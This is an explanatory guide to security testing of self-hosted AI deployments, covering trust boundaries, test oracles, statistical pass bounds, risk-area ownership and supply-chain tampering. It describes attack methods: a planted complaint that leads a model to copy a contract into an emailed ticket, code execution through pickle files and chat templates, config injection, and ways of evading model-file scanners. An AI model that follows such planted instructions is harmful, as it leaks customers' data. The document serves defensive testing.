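# Security testing of AI deployment infrastructure: supply chain, resources, plugins, fine-tuning and model access

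## What is AI deployment infrastructure, and what does a security test of it establish?

AI deployment infrastructure is the software and hardware that stores a trained model, loads it, runs it for users and connects it to other programs. It includes the files that hold the model, the servers and graphics processors (GPUs) that compute its answers, the service that gives users access, and the tools that the model can call. It does not include the model's learned behaviour, meaning what the model knows and how it tends to answer. A company can study that behaviour at length without learning whether a stranger could copy the model off the server. The *AI Security Overview* in the OWASP AI Exchange, an open guide from the software-security foundation OWASP, warns that findings about a model do not automatically apply to the application, tools and deployment around it.

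How much a company has to test depends on how much of the system it runs. If it calls a hosted model, the supplier operates the systems that serve it. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, a company that runs someone else's model on its own machines is also responsible for choosing the model, the integrity of the files, hardening and isolating the servers, patching, and capacity. Fine-tuning (training the model further on new data) adds the training data, the training pipeline and the resulting files to these responsibilities.

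The example used throughout is a company in this last position. It runs an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on its own GPUs. Open-weight means that the developer has published the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Users reach the model through a gateway, a service that checks who they are, applies limits and forwards their requests. The company serves several business customers and trains a separate adapter for each on records that the customer supplies. An adapter is a small file of extra weights, often made by a method called LoRA, that changes the base model's behaviour. The model can call three tools: document search, a ticketing system and a code runner. All customers share the base model, the GPUs and the tools, but none should ever see another's documents.

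The layout depends partly on the model's size. vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, which documents a widely used program for running models, lists a 405-billion-parameter model at roughly 810 gigabytes, or two bytes per parameter. At that rate, the example model needs about 140 gigabytes, more than one 80-gigabyte GPU can hold. In this example, the company therefore uses a server with four such GPUs. Each holds about 35 gigabytes of weights, leaving the rest of its memory for work in progress.

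### The path of a request

A user at one of the customers asks for a summary of this month's complaints about late deliveries, and for a ticket about the worst of them. The request first reaches the gateway, which checks the user's identity, applies limits on rate and length, and chooses which adapter to use. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* explains that the "model" field of a request can name an adapter as well as a base model. A gateway that passed this field on unchecked would therefore let a customer request another customer's adapter.

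The orchestration loop, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) call it in *The Token Not Taken*, is a program behind the gateway. It assembles the text the model will receive: the company's instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the three tools, and the user's request. It sends this text to the inference engine, the program that loads the weights and computes answers.

In the vLLM engine, an API server process receives the request and splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An engine core process decides which requests to handle at each step and manages the KV cache, the GPU memory that holds intermediate results for tokens already read. One worker process per GPU does the arithmetic. The example server has four GPUs, so it runs six processes in total. The model produces its output one token at a time, and the API server streams it back.

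That output may be an answer, or it may be structured text that names a tool and its arguments. The orchestration loop parses the text and forwards any tool call it finds. Many deployments do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools. The version released on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) dropped the opening handshake and the session identifier, and each request now carries its own protocol version and client identity. A tool server that follows this version has to check every call separately and cannot rely on an earlier login. The tool returns a result, the loop adds it to the text, and the model runs again. For the delivery complaints, this happens at least twice, once for document search and once for ticketing, before the user receives a final answer through the gateway.

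A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parties with different rights, such as the gateway. Another lies between the document search and the model, because a document may contain text written by an outsider, which enters the same stream as the company's instructions. The OWASP AI Exchange notes that such text can influence the model even when engineers meant it to be only data. The code runner is a third boundary, because it runs text from the model as a program on a company machine.

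### The path of a model file

The model has to reach the server before any request arrives. Its developer publishes it on a public hub such as Hugging Face. The company downloads it into an internal registry, its own store of approved files, and the server copies it from there to local disk. Each worker process then loads its share of the weights into GPU memory.

Model weights are only one part of the supply chain. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes a supply-chain attacker who can tamper with model files, tokenizers, software packages, plug-ins or the files that describe tools. A changed tokenizer alters the model's input without changing the weights, so a check on the weights alone would miss it.

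Adapters are meant to come from inside the company rather than from a hub, but a serving system may be able to load them directly from one. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, a guide to its Dynamo serving software, lists local disk, S3 cloud storage and the Hugging Face hub as sources from which a running server can load an adapter. vLLM can also load adapters while running, but its documentation warns against using the feature in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. A server that fetches a file directly from a hub bypasses the company's registry and any checks placed there.

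Successfully loading an adapter also proves little. For models that divide their weights among "experts", vLLM has an option to serve adapters in two different layouts at once. With this option on, vLLM accepts the layout the operator declares without inspecting the file, so a wrong declaration produces garbage output and no error message.

### The ordinary kinds of security test

Security testers already have a stock of methods, and most of them apply to these two paths.

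Dependency scanning compares the versions of installed software with public catalogues of known flaws, especially the CVE list, which gives each flaw its own number. NVD's *CVE-2026-48746*, for instance, records a flaw in vLLM from version 0.3.0 until 0.22.0 that lets a caller use the API without the required key. If the example company runs a version in that range, a scanner should report it. The comparison is harder for AI software because projects number their releases irregularly. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools expecting ordinary version numbers either stop with an error or misjudge labels such as "b7824", which the engine llama.cpp uses for a build.

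Configuration review means comparing a system's settings with what its owners intended. According to vLLM's *Security* page, the engine's API key protects only addresses that begin with /v1, and other addresses on the same server give access to the same model without a key. A reviewer of the example deployment would therefore check that the gateway forwards only a short list of permitted addresses and that users cannot bypass it.

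In a penetration test, people with permission try to break in, often by combining several small flaws. In fuzzing, a program sends many malformed or random inputs, such as damaged PDF files for the document search, and checks for crashes and other faults. Red teamers start from an attacker's goal, such as getting one customer's contracts into another customer's answers, and try any route that might reach it, including text written to mislead the model.

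Yang and colleagues, who built a testing framework at Tencent, distinguish four kinds of evidence that these methods yield: a visible signature such as a version number, reasoning about what code or text means, behaviour seen while the system runs, and statistics over many attempts. They count a test only if it can produce the kind of evidence needed to establish the property in question. For example, a version scan can show that a flawed engine is running, but not whether the model will pass a stranger's instructions to the code runner.

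### Controls and test oracles

A control is a measure meant to prevent, limit or detect an attack. A test oracle is the rule for deciding whether an observed result is a failure. A test needs both, and people more often leave the oracle vague.

Say the company's control is to cut the code runner off from the internet, so that nobody can use it to send documents out. The testers have the code runner execute a harmless program that tries to contact a machine they own. Their oracle is the connection record on that machine, and any contact from the code runner is a failure. They could instead check the model's output, but it may describe the connection as blocked when the data got out. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends pairing each attack input with its own detection method, and describes detection at the point of effect as generally better than scanning the model's output.

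The choice of oracle can change whether a test passes or fails. Suppose document search returns a passage from the wrong customer's files, but the model does not use it. The answer looks normal to the user, and an oracle that checks only the final answer records a pass. The OWASP AI Exchange counts this as a failure of the search tool, because the passage has already crossed the trust boundary.

Under the same guide, testers should first confirm that a control works under normal conditions. Otherwise, a broken code runner would appear secure in the test results because it blocks every attack.

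It also advises sending forged tool calls directly to the layer that checks permissions, without involving a model. This is close to ordinary software testing because the check either rejects a forbidden call or lets it through, and repeating the test under the same conditions should give the same result. If the only safeguard is a sentence in the model's instructions, the direct test reveals that.

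### Stating a pass when behaviour varies

When a test has to go through the model, the same input can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Hydari and Iqbal trace this variation to several layers: the engine usually picks each token at random from a list of likely ones, search results change, tools time out, and a small early difference can lead to a different tool call.

Outputs can still vary after the random choice is switched off. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to server load. The engine processes several users' requests together, the size of that batch changes the order in which the GPU adds numbers, and rounding then makes the sums differ slightly. Engineers can remove this effect, but the engine then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025)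 reports an average slowdown of about 34% for the engine SGLang. This deterministic mode is useful for replaying a failure, but a company that does not run its service in this mode still has to test the service it runs.

A single clean run therefore says little, and the result has to be a rate. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

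(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medicine has long used this shortcut. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for n above 30 to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

| Clean trials (n) | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
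|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

So 300 clean trials bound the failure rate near 1%, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. One successful attack among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The formula is the one-sided case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard exact method for yes-or-no counts. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the two-sided form to samples from language models. For 300 clean trials, the two-sided 95% interval has an upper bound of about 1.2%, so a test report should state which version it uses.

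Whether 1% is good enough depends on how many attempts the company's gateway allows and how bad one success would be. The company needs to know both before it sets a target rate. At a true rate of 1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. At 0.1%, the chance is just under 10%.

Repeated trials may not be independent. If testers send the same input 300 times to an otherwise idle server with random sampling turned off, the outputs may all be identical, in which case the repeats count as only one trial. Data left over from one trial can also affect the next. For example, a ticket from trial 12 may appear in the search results of trial 13. To reduce these problems, testers can reset the tools between trials and run the tests under realistic load.

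The choice of inputs matters as much. If a test tries ten attack texts 30 times each without success, and a given text tends to work either always or never, the evidence is closer to ten trials than to 300, and the upper bound on the success rate is closer to 26% than to 1%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, uses statistical models to separate the sources of variation in AI test results and to estimate how hard each item is. A security test that repeats a few texts many times also needs to account for these sources of variation.

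Even a well-run test bounds the failure rate only for inputs like those tried. Attackers search for a text that works, rather than drawing at random from the testers' collection, and can reuse it once they find it. The bound also applies only to the system tested, since a new adapter, tool or set of instructions can change the result. A defensible statement of a pass for the example deployment might read: "We ran 300 independent trials against the production versions of the model, adapter, gateway and tools, each with a different attack text drawn from a named collection. The code runner made no outside connection in any trial. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate for texts of this kind is 1%."

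## How do the risk areas divide, and what must a programme cover?

A clean test result for the code runner covers only one control at one trust boundary. To decide what else to test, the company has to divide the deployment into areas and give each an owner. Several organisations have published such divisions, which differ from one another.

### The published divisions

On 26 November, OWASP (2025) released version 1 of its AI Testing Guide, which groups tests by the layer of the system they examine. The guide's repository contains 32 tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data. The six infrastructure tests cover supply chain tampering, resource exhaustion, plugin boundary violations, capability misuse, fine-tuning poisoning and development-time model theft. Because the guide's stated aim is trustworthiness, which is broader than security,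 it also includes tests for hallucinations, biased content and over-reliance on AI, and a company could complete much of it without learning much about its servers.

Closely related tests sit in different layers. Fine-tuning poisoning is tested in the infrastructure layer, but poisoned training sets are tested in the model layer. The infrastructure layer also covers development-time theft, while model extraction (building a replica by querying a model) falls in the application layer. None of the 32 test titles mentions the theft of weights from a production server. The nearest is "runtime exfiltration", in the data layer, so a team that ran only the six infrastructure tests could easily overlook such theft.

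Google's *SAIF risk map components*, part of its Secure AI Framework, uses the same four layers but places plugins differently. Google counts framework code, training and tuning, storage, and serving as infrastructure, and puts agents and plugins in the application layer. Two companies could therefore both report that they had tested their infrastructure when only one had tested its plugins.

The OWASP AI Exchange, a separate project of the same foundation, divides testing by kind into three strategies. Conventional security testing looks for ordinary flaws in software and configuration. Model performance validation runs the model on a fixed set of inputs and compares the outputs with what its owners expect. It is used in security to detect whether somebody has permanently changed the model's behaviour by poisoning. AI security testing simulates attacks on the model. In the example deployment,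 scanning the inference engine for known flaws is conventional security testing, rerunning a set of support questions after each new adapter is model performance validation, and planting instructions in a complaint letter is AI security testing.

The OWASP AI Exchange also sorts threats by whether they enter during development, through the model's input, or by another route into the running system. Model theft appears three times because an attacker can copy files from the development environment, break into the deployed system, or collect enough answers to build a replica. The second of these covers theft from a production server, which the Testing Guide's titles omit. The AI Exchange concentrates on assets specific to AI and leaves others, such as a user database, to existing security guides, so the example company would need another list for its ticketing system.

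These divisions do not correspond one to one. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, matches the threat of tampering with a foundation model to two of Google's risks, one OWASP category and one technique in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. A company that added up findings across these frameworks would count the same flaw several times. It is simpler to assign work by one framework and record the other labels as cross-references.

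### A working rule

Five areas are enough for the example deployment.

| Area | Trust boundary | Assets at risk | OWASP infrastructure tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Between outside publishers and the company's registry | Model files, packages and the machines that load them | Supply chain tampering |
| Resources | Between users who share the same GPUs | Capacity, budget and data in shared memory | Resource exhaustion |
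| Plugins and tools | Between the model and its tools | Documents, tickets and machines that the tools can reach | Plugin boundary violations; capability misuse |
| Fine-tuning | Between those who supply training records and the training pipeline | The adapters' behaviour | Fine-tuning poisoning |
| Model access | Between people or programs and the model they want to use or copy | Use of the model and secrecy of the adapters | Development-time model theft |

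Testers can assign a case to a risk area by identifying the first trust boundary the attacker crossed. This boundary also determines the owner, because the control that should have stopped the attack belongs there. How serious the case is, and whether a second area should test for it too, depends on which asset was harmed.

Three Intel researchers, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), support the emphasis on assets in *Threat Modeling for AI*. They argue that defenders must know what an attacker wants to influence before they can judge how a flaw affects an AI system. They also point out that ordinary flaws can enable AI-specific attacks. For example, a code injection flaw may let an attacker alter a model's inputs and so mislead other users. But sorting cases by asset alone would not give each case one owner, because an attacker could reach a customer's documents through any of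 the five areas.

The supply chain area needs a narrow definition, or it covers almost everything. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* includes training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. That breadth suits purchasing, but for assigning tests it works better to limit the area to files and packages that were already harmful when the company accepted them, and to cover customers' training records under fine-tuning.

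All five risk areas depend on the inference engine and the GPUs, so a sixth area for them is unnecessary. A flaw in either belongs under the area whose boundary it breaches. For instance, the vLLM flaw that lets callers skip the API key belongs under model access.

### Four hard cases

Some model file formats can carry program code, which runs when a server opens the file. The attacker crosses from the public hub into the registry, so this is a supply-chain case, and its owner is whoever approves files for the registry. Testing the model's answers does not prevent the attack, because the code runs before the model has answered anything. The code has the same permissions as the worker process that loaded it and may be able to read every customer's adapter, so the owner of model access should test what a worker process can reach.

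The supply-chain owner handles a poisoned adapter from a hub, using the fine-tuning team's tests for backdoors. The harm is a backdoor in an adapter, as in a fine-tuning case, but the company did not train the adapter, so no control on its own training data could have stopped the attack. The OWASP AI Exchange classes the threat as supply-chain poisoning if a supplier trains or fine-tunes the model, and as poisoning of the company's data or development environment if the company does.

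**A thief might use a stolen key to run up costs.** The AI Exchange files overuse that leads to high cost under resource exhaustion, but the working rule assigns this case to model access because the thief first crossed the gateway by posing as a customer. The harmed asset is the budget, so the resources owner also tests whether a spending limit stops the loss once the thief is inside. If a customer ran up the same bill with its own key, the case would belong to resources alone, because nobody would have posed as someone else to get past the identity check.

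Suppose a user at one customer sees a passage from another customer's contract. If the document search tool returned it, the case belongs to plugins. If the gateway attached the wrong identity to the request, it belongs to model access, and if the engine mixed up data in shared memory, it belongs to resources. Testers may have to assign the case provisionally and move it once they find the cause.

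Google's *SAIF Risk Map* helps with assigning ownership because it marks, for each of 15 risks, the components where somebody could introduce it and those where people could encounter it. In the contract example, support staff would probably notice the problem first, but only the people who maintain the search tool's permission check could fix it. The owner should be one named person on the team responsible for the component where the problem starts, and that person has to close the case. Other teams can contribute tests and reports.

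Sometimes a supplier handles a risk for the company. If the supplier will not explain how, the OWASP AI Exchange gives the company three options: accept the risk, add its own protections, or not use the supplier. Someone in the company has to make that choice, so even an outsourced risk needs an internal owner.

### Fixing the scope

The OWASP AI Exchange sets out AI security testing in eight steps:

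1. Define the objectives and scope.
2. Understand the system.
3. Identify potential threats.
4. Develop attack scenarios.
5. Run the tests.
6. Assess the risks.
7. Prioritise and reduce them.
8. Retest after the fixes.

Half of the steps come before anybody runs an attack, and they largely determine what the results will mean.

The work starts with an inventory, because anything left off it usually goes untested. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends drawing the flow of data, instructions and actions through the system, listing the parts at each step, and giving each part an owner or supplier. For the example company, the list includes the base model, tokenizer, adapters, training records, engine, gateway, orchestration loop, standing instructions, search index, three tools, keys and logs.

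A threat model then turns the inventory into a list of plausible attacks. The AI Exchange uses questions about the system to select threats from its catalogue, and most of the catalogue applies to the example company. An outside developer trained the base model, so supply-chain poisoning applies. The company trains adapters on customers' records, so data poisoning and leaks of those records apply too. It runs the model itself, so an attacker might alter the deployed weights. The model also reads documents and calls tools, so text planted in a document might trigger an action.

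The same process removes threats that would do little harm. An attacker gains nothing by stealing the base weights, because the developer has already published them, but the adapters may reveal something about the records used to train them. A test of model theft should therefore concentrate on the adapters, even though they are much smaller files than the base weights.

Some exclusions depend on other controls. The AI Exchange gives the example of a company whose only concern is leaked data and whose system cannot send data to an attacker. For that company, planted instructions remain a theoretical threat that it need not treat. In the example deployment, that reasoning would rely partly on the code runner having no internet connection. If a test showed that the code runner could reach the internet, the company would have to bring planted instructions back into scope.

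The scope also has to state the attacker's starting access. Useful starting points for the example are:

- an outsider with no account;
- a user with a valid key at one customer;
- somebody who can get a document into the search index;
- a customer who supplies training records;
- an employee who can write to the registry.

The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers who try to plant false documents to use the access a real attacker would have, such as a wiki edit or a ticket comment. Testers can also start with more access, such as a stolen database password, to learn how far the damage would spread. That is a legitimate test, but it doesn't measure how hard the password would be to steal. Readers can't tell the two kinds of result apart unless the report states the starting access.

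Depth means how hard the testers tried. The AI Exchange advises setting minimum coverage before testing starts: which layers to test, how deeply, and with how large a collection of attacks. For systems in which a model calls tools, it lists the layers as the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure, and communication between agents. The company in the example has only one model, so it can mark communication between agents as not applicable and give the reason. The AI Exchange also recommends separate tests for single messages and long conversations, because a model that resists an attack in one message may fail to resist one spread over many turns.

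For document search, a minimum might read: "We will test every route by which documents enter the index, with accounts from at least two customers. We will send 300 attack texts through those routes and run 50 conversations of ten or more turns." The team chooses the numbers, but fixing them in advance stops it from testing until the budget runs out and then calling the result complete.

### Coverage gaps as findings

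Every programme leaves some threat categories untested, and the OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to report them explicitly because "coverage gaps are findings". For document search, it also counts an untested route into the index as a finding.

If the testers had no access to the system customers use to upload training records, the report would, under the rule, include an entry such as "upload route not tested: no test account", with an owner and a date, like any other flaw. Without that entry, the report might contain no fine-tuning findings, and a manager could easily take that for a pass.

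The rule can produce a long list of gaps. The company can rank them by the assets behind them, so that an untested route to customers' records comes before an untested status page. It should also separate gaps from justified exclusions. A test skipped for lack of time still needs work, but one that doesn't apply because there is only one model needs none unless the design changes.

Some gaps will remain because the company cannot inspect a supplier's work. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues ask defenders to state and justify their security assumptions about suppliers' components, even completely closed ones. For the base model, the company might record its assumption that the developer's training data contained no deliberate backdoor, and its reasons for believing it. The researchers also count validation results as an asset to protect, because the results can show an attacker where a model is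 weak. A list of untested routes is at least as useful to an attacker, so the company should restrict who can read it.

### Chains across areas

A fixed list of areas has a serious weakness because attackers can combine flaws from several of them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue that defenders cannot understand a flaw's full impact without considering how it combines with others, which may be at a different level of the system or on someone else's infrastructure.

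Researchers have shown such combinations in practice. Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, examined custom tuning jobs on Google's Vertex AI cloud platform. The jobs ran under a service identity whose excessive default permissions let the researchers list, read and export stored data that should have been out of reach. A check for poisoned training records would not have revealed this route from fine-tuning to a data leak. IBM's *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks that exploit the links between notebooks, cloud computing, model storage and registries. An attacker who enters through one can gain further rights, move to the others, and steal or poison models.

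An attack that chains several areas together can succeed even when each area passes its own tests. Suppose an outsider sends one of the example company's customers a complaint containing hidden instructions. Document search returns it to the right customer. The model follows the instructions, looks up a contract that the user may read, and copies a passage into a ticket. The ticketing system accepts the ticket because the model has permission to create one, and emails a copy to the person who complained. Part of the contract has left the company, although search and ticketing both applied their permissions correctly and the attack never used the code runner.

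A programme should keep the list and add tests that start from a goal. The OWASP AI Exchange separates coverage-driven testing, which works through the known surfaces and controls, from red teaming, in which testers may pursue their goal across several sessions. For document search, it suggests testing whether text planted in a document can lead to a tool call. In the contract example, the plugin owner would take the overall case because the outsider's text first crossed a boundary between document search and the model. The ticketing team would get its own task because removing the automatic email may be the quickest fix.

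Scenario tests cannot cover every chain either. Five areas give 20 ordered pairs and 60 ordered sequences of three, even before counting the different flaws within each area. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest narrowing the search by recording which AI assets each known flaw could affect, and reusing that record whenever a new kind of attack appears. The company could then choose a few valuable assets, such as the adapters and customers' contracts, and look for combinations of recorded flaws that lead to them.

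This still depends on the testers knowing the individual flaws. The OWASP AI Exchange also accepts that when a model can combine many tools over several steps, nobody can specify every possible workflow in advance. A percentage of "chains covered" would therefore have no meaningful denominator. A report is more informative if it gives each scenario's goal, the attacker's starting access, the time the testers spent, and how far they got.

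## How do you test whether models and packages have been tampered with?

The supply-chain owner at the example company has to account for every file that an outsider wrote and a company machine will open. The weights take up most of the disk space, but several serious flaws and attacks in 2026 involved the smaller files around them.

In the table below, a chat template is a small program that arranges the company's instructions and the conversation in the layout the model expects. A container image is a single package holding a program and everything it needs to run.

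| Item from outside | What a tampered copy could do | Harmless change for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run code on loading, in some formats; change the model's behaviour | Alter one byte of one weight |
| Adapter | The same, for one customer | Alter one byte of one weight |
| Tokenizer | Change the input the model receives | Swap two rare tokens |
| Chat template | Run code or add instructions | Add a space |
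| Configuration file | Direct the loader to code elsewhere | Add an unused field |
| Loading script | Run any code | Add a comment |
| Python package | Run any code, on installation or later | Add a comment and rebuild |
| Container image | Replace any program inside it | Add an empty file |

### Why opening a model can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a pickle file as a program for a small virtual machine inside Python. One instruction imports a function by name, and another calls it with arguments from the file. Developers use these instructions to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can name a function that runs shell commands as the file loads.

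Security researchers have warned about this since 2011, but PyTorch, the main framework for building models, still adopted pickle as its official format in 2018. According to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025), that effectively made pickle the industry standard.

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds weight values and no function calls, so the weights file can no longer contain hidden code. The values may still carry a backdoor, and the format does not protect the template, the configuration file or any scripts that come with the model. Developers often leave an older pickle copy in the same repository. Kellas and colleagues looked at Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 and found pickle models in about 44.9% of them. About 21% had only pickle models. They identified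 formats by file extension, so the figures are approximate.

PyTorch also has a restricted loader, on by default since version 2.6, that blocks any function not on a short list of allowed ones. It blocks some harmless models too. In a sample of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, Kellas and colleagues found that 219 had at least one model the loader would block. Some libraries, including the text-processing library flair, turn the loader off to avoid this. A tester should therefore search the company's code and its installed libraries for anything that disables it.

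Two flaws from 2026 let code run without pickle. In the first, CVE-2026-5760, an attacker could publish a GGUF model file with harmful Python code in its chat template. The code ran after somebody loaded the model in the SGLang engine and a request reached the engine's reranking endpoint, which sorts documents by relevance. According to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, SGLang processed such templates without a sandbox, which would have limited what the code could do.

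Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the SGLang flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity (*CVE-2026-5760*, 2026). CERT/CC recommended a sandboxed template processor but had not heard back from the maintainers when it last updated its notice on 27 April. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected, so SGLang users should run 0.5.11 or later.

The other flaw was in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models. Users leave its trust_remote_code setting off to stop a model from running its own code. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a way around this. The loader copied every field from the model's configuration file, including internal ones that outsiders were never meant to set. One of these could name another repository on the hub, and the library would download a Python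 package from there and run it.

According to Pluto Security, the flaw affects Transformers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only when the optional "kernels" package is installed. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reported that Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026 and Pluto disclosed the flaw publicly on 4 June. The public record, OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, so a dependency scanner that relies on it will also flag releases that Pluto considers safe.

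Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions over 27 weeks. That figure overstates the exposure, because the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. The bigger concern for a company that relies on updates is that vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installs nearly three months after the fix.

OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) records another case in which a model repository could override the same setting. Testers should therefore check what happens when a model loads, regardless of the setting. The company's servers should also be unable to reach the hub. Checking the configuration file's hash would not have detected the Pluto attack, because the harmful code was in a different repository.

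### Building the inventory

Testers can build the inventory by recording every file that the server's processes read between startup and the first answer, and by listing the installed packages and container images. They then compare the inventory with the company's own list and report anything missing from that list as a finding.

The inventory should also cover the tools that build and check the software. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM, a popular gateway program for language models. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords and sent them to an address the project did not own. The maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in their release pipeline.

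LiteLLM's maintainers warn that agent frameworks and MCP servers may bring it in as a dependency, so a company could have installed it without choosing to. A list of only the packages that engineers selected would not include it.

### Pinning each item to a hash

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If one byte changes, the hash changes, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. A company pins a model or package by recording the hash of an approved copy and rejecting any copy whose hash differs.

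Version numbers are a weaker check than hashes. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, points out that the common command "pip freeze" does not produce a secure lock file because it records versions without hashes. Tags in a code repository have a similar weakness because, unlike commit hashes, they can be moved to different code. The tester should also look for container images and hub models referenced as "latest" or "main", since those labels point to whatever somebody uploaded last.

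PyPI used the LiteLLM attack to estimate what share of installations did not pin a version. Users downloaded the altered versions more than 119,000 times in 2 hours and 32 minutes, and PyPI concluded that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were fetching the newest version. LiteLLM says the exposure lasted about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer period fits the download count better, because at PyPI's estimated rate of 1,700 installs a minute, 40 minutes would produce only 68,000 installs of any version. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its dependencies were pinned.

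A hash shows only that a file has not changed since somebody approved it. An engineer who created a lock file during the LiteLLM attack would have pinned the malware. PyPI therefore also recommends a cooldown, a rule that the installer ignores packages released in the last few days. Three days would have been more than enough for that attack and for a related one on the package telnyx, which PyPI stopped after 3 hours and 42 minutes. A cooldown can also delay urgent security fixes, so the company needs a way to let those through. A tester can check the rule by trying to install a package released that morning through the build system, which should block it.

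For each item in the inventory, the tester checks that a hash exists and finds the program that compares it. A comparison at download will not catch a file that somebody alters later in the registry or on the server's disk, so the last comparison should come just before a worker process opens the file. If the server reads 2 gigabytes a second, hashing the example model's 140 gigabytes adds about 70 seconds to startup.

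### Substituting an altered file

Testers check this control directly by changing a file and trying to deploy it. They work on a copy of the deployment that serves no customers. They first deploy the approved files to confirm that the system works, then replace one file at a time with an altered version from the table above.

The alteration to the weights file should leave it usable. If a tester damages the start of the file, the loader may crash and stop the deployment even without a hash check. Changing the least significant byte of one weight has almost no effect on the answers, so the model loads and runs normally unless a hash check stops it. The test passes if no process opens the altered file and the responsible team gets an alert. It fails if the server starts and answers a request.

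Testers should make the substitution both in the company's registry and on the server's disk. If the engine can load adapters while it is running, they should repeat the test with an adapter loaded that way, since this may skip the startup checks.

They should also repeat the test with the access of an employee who can write to the registry, this time altering the file and updating its recorded hash to match. If the deployment goes ahead, the hash list gives no protection against that employee or anyone who steals the employee's password. The company can fix this by storing the list where registry users cannot change it, or by signing it with a key they do not hold.

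### What scanners miss

Many companies and hubs scan model files for malicious code, but studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a clean scan is weak evidence that a file is safe. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) inserted malicious code into each of 1,000 harmless models from Hugging Face in three ways, producing 3,000 test files. They also scanned 3,000 unaltered models to count false alarms.

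| Tool | Method | Malicious files flagged, of 3,000 | Harmless files flagged, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Looks for known dangerous functions | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Looks for known dangerous functions | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Checks functions against an approved list and traces data | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Refuses functions not on its list | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches what it does | 2,681 | 0 |

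The two tools that look for known dangerous functions found nothing because the files used functions missing from their lists. Fickling caught all of them but also flagged 94% of the harmless models, so its warnings would be nearly useless.

PyTorch's loader did well except against one attack, where it stopped only 39 of 1,000 files. In that attack, the victim first installs a package that replaces an approved Python function with a malicious one of the same name. This is a limited failure of the loader, because a victim who installs the package has already let the attacker's code onto the machine. But it shows that scanning a model without its packages is not enough. When Pradhan and colleagues uploaded examples to Hugging Face, this attack passed all five of the site's scanners. The other two attacks each raised a warning from only one scanner.

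Liu and colleagues had earlier found 22 routes by which common AI libraries load pickle data, and the four scanners they tested all missed 19 of them. Some libraries unpack an archive or decompress a file before loading the pickle inside, and a scanner may not follow those steps. The researchers also found 133 ordinary library functions that an attacker could misuse, and the best scanner missed 89% of them.

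Both teams built their files to evade scanners, so these are miss rates against a capable attacker. They don't show what share of the malicious files already on hubs goes undetected. Pradhan and colleagues cite one search that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 on Hugging Face (roughly one in 8,400) and another that found 14 among 12,793 (roughly one in 900). Both rates are minimums because the searches could have missed files. Kellas and colleagues cite a study in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year.

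False alarms matter a great deal when malicious models are this rare. If ten of 9,000 models were malicious, a tool with Fickling's results would flag all ten, along with about 8,500 harmless ones.

For the example company, the simplest control is to refuse pickle files. A tester can check this by submitting a harmless pickle file with a safetensors extension. The registry should inspect the contents and reject the file. If the company must accept pickle, it could use a loader with rules tailored to each library. Kellas and colleagues built one that blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones, so somebody would need to review about one in five harmless models.

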